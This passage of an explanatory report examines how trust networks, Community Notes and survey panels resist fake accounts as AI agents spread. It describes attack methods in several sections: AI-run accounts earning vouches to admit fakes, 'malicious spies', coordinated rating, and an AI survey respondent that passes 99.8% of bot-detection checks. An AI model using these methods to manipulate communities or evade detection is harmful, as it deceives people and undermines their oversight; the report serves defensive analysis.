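Here $t^{(k)}$ lists each account's trust after round $k$. $C$ holds the scaled ratings, and each row shows how one account divides its trust. The list $p$ divides one unit of trust among the seeds, and $a$ is the share of trust that returns to the seeds in every round. An account's ratings count in proportion to how much others trust it.

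Suppose Ana is the only seed and trusts Ben completely. Ben gives 80% of his trust to Ana and 20% to a fake account, X. X trusts only another fake, Y, and Y trusts only X. With $a = 0.2$, the scores develop like this:

| Round | Ana | Ben | X (fake) | Y (fake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.570 | 0.026 | 0.102 |
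| Settled | 0.410 | 0.328 | 0.146 | 0.117 |

In round 2, for example, X receives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 from Ben, while Ana receives 0.2 as the seed and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 from Ben.

The two fakes end up with about 26% of all trust because one careless member, Ben, trusts X. If he withdrew that trust, both fakes would fall to zero. If X trusted a thousand fakes instead of one, and they all trusted X in return, the thousand would share Y's 0.117. Without a seed, so that $a$ was zero and everyone started with equal trust, the fakes would keep half of all trust even if Ben didn't trust X. If he did, they would eventually get all of it, because trust would flow into the pair and never leave.

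Ruderman proved a general limit for PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which uses essentially the same calculation. If no fake account is a seed, the fakes' total trust is at most $1/a - 1$ times the trust the deceived members held before the attack. With $a = 0.15$, deceived members who held 1% of all trust could give the fakes at most about 5.7%. A larger $a$ gives more protection but keeps more trust close to the seeds.

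In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, EigenTrust cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to 10% when 40% of participants were malicious and rated one another highly. A more effective attack used "malicious spies". These accounts sent out only good files, so their own uploads never gave them away, and they passed the trust they earned to accomplices who sent bad ones. To achieve 5,000 bad downloads, the attackers had to supply about 400 good ones, compared with more than 1,000 when every malicious account mixed good files with bad. An AI-run account that answers questions well and occasionally vouches for another account would work the same way.

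### Ten or twenty fakes per link

*SybilLimit*, a 2008 design by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, starts from a network of real-world relationships. An attacker can create unlimited fake accounts and link them to each other freely, but only an honest person can create a link from the honest part of the network to a fake account. SybilLimit's guarantee depends on the number of these links, called attack edges.

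Each account sends many short random walks from friend to friend and registers at the last link each walk crosses. In a network with ten million links, each account sends on the order of 3,000 walks. One user accepts another if at least one of their final links matches. Two honest users will probably have a match for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday. A fake's walk can enter the honest part of the network only through an attack edge, and each final link has room for one account per round of walks, which limits how many fakes can register there. A further rule limits how many accounts can be accepted through the same final link.

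If there are $n$ honest users and $g$ attack edges,

$$\text{accepted fakes} \lesssim g \times \log n$$

up to a constant factor. The theorem has two main conditions. The honest part of the network has to be *fast mixing*, meaning that a walk of roughly log $n$ steps ends almost anywhere with equal probability. Attack edges also have to be fewer than the order of $n / \log n$. Nearly every honest user will then, with high probability, accept nearly all the other honest users and no more than about log $n$ fakes per attack edge.

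For a million users, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. Yu and colleagues measured about 10 fake accounts per edge in a test on an artificial network of that size.

| Attack edges | Fakes at 20 per edge | Fakes at 10 per edge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

With 50 attack edges, fakes make up about 0.1% of all accepted accounts, whether the attacker creates ten thousand or ten billion. With 5,000, they make up about 9%, even though at most one honest member in 200 made a mistake. At the measured rate, fakes would outnumber honest users at nearly 100,000 edges. Yu and colleagues proved that any defence based on mixing must let in at least a constant number of fakes per edge, so a cleverer algorithm of this type can't do much better.

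A forum can set a tighter limit on votes than on membership. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that limits fake votes to the number of attack edges. Fifty edges would give an operator at most 50 votes on a post instead of about 1,000, though 50 votes are still plenty in a quiet thread.

### How a likeable agent earns the links

These limits are reassuring only if attack edges stay scarce. Yu and colleagues had good reason to expect that in 2008, because their links represented trust between people who knew each other. They warned that ratings and past transactions indicate much weaker trust. A forum rarely knows who its members' friends are, so it is likely to use those weaker signals.

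Suppose it takes ten hours of friendly conversation, spread over several months, to persuade someone to vouch for an account. A person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to earn 5,000 such links. Language models can carry on all 5,000 conversations at once, so an operator can now earn many more links, although the number of fake accounts per link hasn't changed.

Members may have good reason to vouch for an AI agent. If it has spent six months fixing people's code, they are right that its past work has been useful. The University of Zurich's AI accounts won more than 10,000 karma on r/changemyview, which shows how readily people reward a good comment without knowing who wrote it. If every upvote counted as a full link in a SybilLimit network of a million users, 10,000 upvotes could admit 200,000 fake accounts. A sensible design would give each upvote much less weight,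 but honest newcomers would then need many more upvotes to be recognised.

Network algorithms can also miss fake accounts that each make their own friends. SybilLimit assumes that fakes form a large cluster with only a few links to real users, but researchers found fake accounts on the Chinese social network RenRen that had few links to one another and many to real users. If 1,000 agents each earn five links to real users, they have 5,000 links in total and don't need a cluster of fakes behind them. The algorithm would treat each agent as an ordinary member with five friends.

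Even a perfect proof-of-personhood check wouldn't keep automated accounts out if verified people let agents run their accounts. A site could instead penalise members who vouch for accounts that later misbehave, as Google was believed to do with websites that linked to spam. That would make members more careful, but also less willing to vouch for strangers.

### EigenKarma's personal scores

EigenKarma, a prototype that volunteers were testing in a few online communities in early 2023, gives each reader a different view of everyone's karma. When a reader upvotes a post, it adds a little to their trust in its author, and that trust spreads to people the author has upvoted. If someone gets a million upvotes from accounts a reader has no connection to, the score that reader sees doesn't change.

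EigenKarma has no single global score. It calculates trust separately for each reader, starting from that reader's own upvotes. Fake accounts that upvote one another gain nothing until a real person upvotes one of them. But EigenKarma counts an upvote as a small amount of trust in the comment's author, and upvoting a useful comment is much easier than deciding to trust whoever wrote it. A helpful AI account can therefore enter thousands of personal networks by posting one good comment in each popular thread, then pass on some of that trust by upvoting other accounts.

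Personal scores also reveal whom people trust. In the 2023 version, someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. Someone running automated accounts could use this to find the people whose approval would influence the most users. The developers were considering ways to make such searches harder but didn't expect to hide the network completely.

### Vouching for programmers

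Open-source software projects have begun to use a simpler kind of trust network. On the code-hosting site GitHub, outsiders propose changes by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer must review. *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026) is a tool that requires contributors to have someone vouch for them first. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, argues that the effort of understanding a project used to keep out most poor contributions, and that AI tools have removed this barrier.

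A project using Vouch keeps a text file of approved users. Collaborators who can change the project's code add people by writing "vouch" in a comment, or block them by writing "denounce". When someone opens a pull request, Vouch checks the list and can automatically close the request if they aren't on it. Bots and existing collaborators don't need a vouch. Each project sets its own policy and can choose to block only denounced users.

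Vouch limits the damage from a mistake more tightly than Advogato or SybilLimit. Being vouched for doesn't let a user vouch for others, so one mistaken vouch admits only one account. This protection fails if that account earns the right to change the code, since it can then approve others.

Projects can also import one another's lists, so a user trusted by one project is automatically trusted by any that import its list. This saves newcomers from having to earn trust again in each project, but it also spreads mistakes. If 50 projects import a list with one bad account, that account can contribute to all 50. An attacker who controls an imported list can add as many accounts as they like.

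Vouch attracted attention quickly, but there is little evidence of wide use. Mitchell Hashimoto's project appeared on February 5, 2026, and had 3,024 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 45 copies by February 16. Hashimoto described it as experimental and named one project using it, the terminal program Ghostty. Inspired by Vouch, rosslazer announced in *Show HN* an index that combines the lists from across GitHub and gives more weight to popular projects. rosslazer planned to let projects use the combined score to approve contributors automatically, which would give people a strong reason to fake interest in a popular project to get its vouch.

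Useful work is also becoming a weaker sign of human understanding. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library. De Icaza reports that early AI fixes weren't worth accepting, but that over the past year they have mostly come close to what was needed. This helps maintainers who want working code, but it also means that an operator's agent can earn a vouch by doing the job well.

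The most serious attacks may come after an account has earned trust. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) notes that two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, involved malicious releases from already trusted developer accounts. A vouching list would have let those accounts through. Chiang argues that new limits on outsiders reduce the number of poor submissions but don't replace careful review and tight control over what trusted accounts can do.

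### The price for newcomers

A trust network is most secure when it accepts very few accounts. Ruderman notes that a system that accepts only its seeds, the accounts trusted at the start, resists every attack from outside but is useless. Loosening the criteria admits some honest strangers and some fakes.

Some software projects are now almost closed to outsiders. GitHub lets maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators, and MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that tldraw and Flue refuse all pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI usually wrote them. The maintainers are happy to use AI-written code but want to control the AI, so they prefer to have their own agents make the changes. Human outsiders therefore lose access even though the projects still use AI-written code.

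EigenTrust is designed to give new accounts a way in. They start with zero trust, so nobody would choose them if everyone picked the most trusted source. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had the system choose from the zero-trust accounts 10% of the time, but fake accounts can crowd out honest newcomers in that group. Suppose a forum shows members 1,000 comments a day and reserves 100 places for unknown accounts. If 100 honest newcomers compete with 9,900 fakes, the newcomers get about one place between them. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making accounts harder to create, for example with a CAPTCHA, but software can now solve many CAPTCHAs for less than a cent each.

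Early members can also keep their advantage for reasons that have little to do with merit. In one EigenTrust simulation, 20 honest participants shared files, and everyone downloaded from the most trusted source available. A small early lead brought more downloads, which brought more trust, until one participant supplied almost every file it could. It was a different participant in each run. Choosing sources at random in proportion to their trust largely fixed this, and the busiest participant then handled only 8% of requests. A forum could similarly show each reader a varied selection of comments instead of always putting the most trusted authors first.

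Randomness doesn't help someone who has no route to the seeds. On Advogato, Levien hard-coded the seeds, and an account's capacity to bring in others depended on its distance from them. Levien said that this hadn't caused problems in practice but was still a concern. Someone who shared a language or an employer with the founders could probably find someone to vouch for them within days, while an equally good programmer in another country might know nobody on the site. Ruderman also observed that members were under pressure to rank their friends too highly because they could see one another's certifications. Language models make it harder for newcomers to gain trust, because strangers usually become known by posting something helpful, and established members now have reason to wonder whether a person wrote it.

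## Can a crowd still judge AI-generated content?

A large, varied crowd can still judge whether a note or comment is useful, but crowds are only moderately good at telling whether AI made something. These are separate tasks, since a chatbot's answer about a broken dishwasher can be right when a person's is wrong. In both tasks, a crowd judges better than its individual members only if they make different mistakes, which is less likely when many of them consult the same language model.

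### Guessing whether AI made a picture

In the Reddit community r/RealOrAI, members post images, videos and audio clips, and others say whether AI made them. Some posters already know the answer and challenge the community to guess. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score for how strongly the comments leaned towards AI and asks the poster for the correct answer. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) used these challenges to compare individual members with the whole community.

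Elmas had 205 posts with confirmed answers and comments that gave reasons. Of these posts, 130 were real and 75 were AI-made. The judgements in individual comments were correct 66% of the time, with a bias towards AI. They were correct about 78% of the time on AI-made posts but, judging from the other reported error rates, only about 55% of the time on real ones.

Taking the majority view of each post's reasoned comments helped only when there were at least four of them:

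| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | Majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2, in agreement | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

If commenters made independent mistakes and each was right 66% of the time, a majority of three would be right 73% of the time and a majority of five 78%. The low figure for three comments partly reflects the shared bias, because nine of the 11 posts these groups got wrong were real posts they called AI. The samples are also small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66% for three comments and 68% to 94% for four or more. Posts with an obvious giveaway may also attract more comments, which would make larger groups look more skilled than they are.

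The bot's score, which covers the whole discussion, was right on 72% of 285 posts. The community wrongly called 55 of 166 real posts AI and missed 24 of 119 AI-made ones. Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month. It also seemed to catch a larger share of AI-made posts, so its overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Members seem to have become more suspicious of all posts without getting better at telling real ones from AI-made ones.

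One advantage of discussion over a simple vote is that a single member who finds the original photograph can correct everyone else. Only 4% of individual comments cited an outside check, such as a search that found the original, but 21% of the bot's summaries of discussions mentioned one.

These results may not apply to forum text. Most of the 285 posts were photographs, and people mainly looked for visual faults such as warped hands or impossible backgrounds. Written comments don't have visual faults, and there is usually no original to find. The most encouraging evidence on text is the 2025 experiment in which five people who often wrote with chatbots voted accurately, but not all forum members have that experience.

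### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, usually with links to sources. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", whether a person or an AI wrote it. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets support from people who usually disagree with one another, an approach called *bridging-based ranking*. Meta has adopted X's algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features.

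X converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, then fits a model that predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how generous the rater usually is, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness score. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they are opposed.

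X never asks raters about their politics. The model estimates their viewpoints from which notes they have liked and disliked, and on X these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right. It fits the viewpoints and helpfulness scores to all the ratings, subject to a penalty on large values. The penalty on helpfulness scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model tends to attribute one-sided support to shared politics rather than to the note's helpfulness.

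According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main conditions for showing a note are a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose every rater would give an average note 0.3, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and right-leaning raters have one of 0.5. With plenty of ratings, three notes would score as follows:

| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Helpfulness score | Viewpoint | Shown? |
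|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.80 | No |
| C | 1.0 | No ratings | 0.31 | −0.78 | No |

If 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rated note B, its plain average would be 0.84, higher than note A's 0.80. The model would still score note A well above note B because both sides liked note A. Note C has no ratings from the right, so the model uses its unequal penalties to split the note's support, attributing 0.31 to helpfulness and 0.39 to the raters' shared viewpoint. Thousands more left-leaning raters wouldn't lift note C's score above 0.31. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

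A high score doesn't prove that a note is true, because a note could pass by repeating a mistaken belief that people on both sides share. But in a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

### Too few ratings

The model's penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. It has roughly the effect of adding nine ratings that show no sign of helpfulness:

$$i_n \approx \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k+9}$$

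Here $k$ is the number of ratings, and $\bar{r}$ is the average amount by which they exceed the model's predictions based on the raters' generosity and viewpoints. Note A, with an excess of 0.5, needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an excess of 0.8 needs nine.

Many good notes never get enough ratings to be published. X publishes about one note in ten, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every main check except the required score of 0.40. A third would have reached that score if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least six months old, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

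Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on several measures, than those of some notes X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule would have published about 36,000 more notes, and a separate sample of raters liked them about as much as the notes that only X's system published. But requiring many ratings also protects against small coordinated groups, and relaxing that requirement could weaken the protection. The rule partly addresses this risk by holding a note back if one additional strongly negative rating would disqualify it.

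### AI note writers

In 2025, X began letting AI write Community Notes but still let only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, arguing that people and language models would bring different strengths to writing notes.

The first AI writer on Community Notes began work in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for these writers. A new AI writer has to submit 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and signs that raters would find them unhelpful. After that, its daily limit depends on its success rate, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they reject. An AI writer with a 10% success rate can write 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate can write 500. Raters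 can see which notes AI wrote.

AI writers soon produced many of the notes the public sees. According to an early count in the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to the publication Indicator. In June, X's own AI writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those shown, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. The daily number of notes shown, from people and AI combined, rose 86% in the year after the launch.

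Studies differ on whether X shows AI notes more often than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months, and X showed 13% of its 1,614 notes, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts.

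Much of the conflict comes from which human notes each study counted. R Street Institute counted all of them, including notes on obscure posts that few raters saw. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that users had already flagged to X. Their AI writer had to wait for those flags, so on posts with both kinds of notes, two thirds of the human notes came before the AI notes. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the scoring model holds back notes with fewer ratings.

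When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. In the full data, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Raters were also more likely to credit AI notes with neutral language and good sources. This is good evidence that AI can write notes that people across the political spectrum find helpful. It doesn't show that the AI notes were more accurate, because the researchers measured ratings, which the AI label may have affected.

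X's figures for its own AI writer should be read with similar care. The writer uses so few ratings partly because it deletes a note when early ratings, sometimes only three, suggest that the note will fail. X also trains the writer on what raters have found helpful, which should make its notes clearer and better sourced. But if raters regularly miss some type of mistake, this training won't remove it and could encourage it.

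Indicator's main criticism is that a project meant to broaden participation now depends on a few anonymous bots, whose operators influence which topics and languages it covers. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that people clearly value AI notes. Control may be even more concentrated than Indicator's count of eight suggests, because X runs its own AI note writer through several accounts.

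AI doesn't seem to have driven human writers away, at least at first. According to the R Street Institute, people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a published note had proposals only from AI, and 30% had proposals only from people. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But some people may not have noticed the post, or may not have thought it worth competing with a system that writes faster.

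### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes a one-sided flood of votes ineffective, but it doesn't stop every form of coordination. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford and X estimated from past data that coordinated accounts could lift up to 10.7% of notes that had below-median scores over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each.

That estimate covers only the core rating model, not X's other protections. X looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Because of this research, it also added a check that uses only ratings it requested from contributors. X doesn't show a note if its score from those ratings differs too much from its overall score. An operator can't choose which accounts X asks, just as one can't choose Slashdot's randomly selected moderators. If X asked a random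 1% of contributors about each note, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence.

Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, since a note needs broad support to appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's published algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated people. A coordinated minority of 5–20% could suppress helpful notes that it targeted. Even without coordination, when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published only unhelpful ones.

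The breakdown happened because the algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the final result, which worked while bad raters were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the results, the algorithm no longer identified them as unreliable. The 12% figure depends on how the researchers simulated people's behaviour, and X's newer protections might raise it. However, the simulated system failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest, which fits the real shortage of published notes.

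According to Laprevotte, Meta published only 6% of proposed notes and decided against expanding to more countries because it considered the system too slow and too easy to manipulate.

### When raters make the same mistakes

A crowd's size can be misleading if its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ raters are equally reliable and the correlation between any two raters' errors is $r$. A correlation of 0 means that one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. If each rating has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is

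$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)r\right)$$

With independent raters, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the crowd is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 100 raters with a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about five.

| Raters | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
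| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent raters cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between raters. At a correlation of 0.2, even a million raters are equivalent to at most five independent ones. In a Sybil attack, one operator controls many accounts, and the correlation among them can be close to 1. A hundred such accounts are then equivalent to about one independent rater.

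Honest people can produce the same effect by asking the same chatbot. Suppose 30 of 100 raters adopt one model's verdict and the other 70 judge independently. If the model is about as reliable as a person, the average of all 100 ratings has the same variance as the average of about ten independent ratings. The 30 identical votes add so much shared error that the crowd would be more reliable without them.

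Raters who rely on a model can make the majority more accurate if the model is much more accurate than they are. If five people judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If two of them instead adopt the verdict of a model that is right 95% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

The same model makes a large independent crowd slightly less accurate. If 30 of 101 such people follow it, the majority nearly always agrees with it and is right about 95% of the time, down from 98%. Real crowds rarely reach 98% because their members share biases, as those of r/RealOrAI did. A good model could therefore make many real crowds more accurate, but they would repeat its mistakes.

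Bridging doesn't solve this problem, because it discounts only agreement that follows from a shared viewpoint. Suppose, in the earlier example, that raters on both the left and the right would give a misleading note an average of 0.6. Its helpfulness score would be 0.30, too low for the note to appear. If 30% of raters on each side instead rate it 1 because they asked a model that wrongly approved it, the average rises to 0.72 and the score to 0.42. X would then show the note, because both sides seem to agree.

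Many X users ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether a post is true, and X uses those questions to find posts that need notes. X's own AI note writer also uses versions of Grok to write and check its notes. A rater who asks Grok about one of these notes is therefore consulting a model closely related to the one that wrote it. Nobody has published how many raters do this.

### AI in paid crowds

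Paid surveys provide better evidence of how often AI gets into a supposedly human crowd. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent and tested it on the kinds of questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question asked people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also kept its answers consistent with an invented age, income and education.

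The experiment shows that a sensible set of answers no longer proves that a person gave them, but it doesn't show how many respondents are AI. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues criticise Westwood for withholding the code. They also object that completing one survey is much easier than joining a managed panel, keeping up an identity there and avoiding detection over many surveys. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. It also applies to forums, where writing one convincing comment is easier than keeping an account in good standing.

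In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests to look for AI agents on seven paid platforms. When 211 people took the survey in person, 2.4% failed the tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 8% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

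The most effective test looked at how respondents typed. Six agents that experts had built without seeing the survey all failed at least one of the five tests. A seventh was never caught. Its designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, but did not try to evade one of the tests. The agent took nearly three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. That would put off someone who takes surveys for money, but perhaps not someone who wants to influence the result.

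Suspected AI responses also skewed the results in one direction. When the survey asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspected responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22. A larger sample wouldn't have corrected the original figure, because the suspected responses tended to be higher. Some may have come from people who used AI and thought it acceptable.

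People who ask AI for help are harder to count than fully automated respondents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that nearly a third of crowd workers say they use language models for tasks with a lot of writing. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a small trial in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying a question is a reason to suspect that someone gave it to a chatbot, but it isn't proof.

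Volunteers who rate notes or comments have less reason to cut corners than people paid per survey, so these rates probably overstate how much volunteers use AI. Rating a note also takes one click, whereas the heaviest reported use of AI is for written answers. But a volunteer may well ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar claim, and a site that records only the click can't detect this.

### Help for raters or a substitute for them

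The first argument for AI help is that human attention is scarce. AI can find sources, draft notes and discard weak proposals before anyone spends time on them. R Street Institute calculates that contributors gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for each human one. The difference partly reflects which posts the AI writers chose, but even a smaller saving would let volunteers judge more notes. People also still make the final decision, at least formally.

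X has moved towards closer cooperation between contributors and AI. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok uses their suggestions to revise it. People can correct a draft without writing a better one from scratch.

But AI assistance doesn't always improve human judgement. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams checking whether social-science findings could be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Newer models might do better, but a site shouldn't assume that an AI assistant will improve its raters' decisions.

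The case against AI help is strongest when the crowd is meant to check AI. If one model drafts a note, similar models approve it, and raters ask another copy whether it is right, the number of approvals is a poor measure of how many separate checks took place. Moltbook is an extreme example of machine-made scores being a poor measure of quality, because its agents almost never downvote.

AI does less damage to raters' independence when it finds evidence than when it gives a verdict. Raters can read a linked official report and disagree with the model, but a verdict such as "this note is accurate" gives them little to examine. Links can still steer raters toward the same judgment if the model always selects the same sources.

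A site could ask people to rate a note before showing them any AI analysis, then let them change their rating. The first ratings would show what people thought independently, and the changes would show how much the analysis influenced them. If 60% approved a note at first and 90% did so after reading the analysis, moderators would know to check the analysis. But asking twice would take more of the volunteers' time, and the site still couldn't tell whether someone had consulted a chatbot in another window before giving the first rating.
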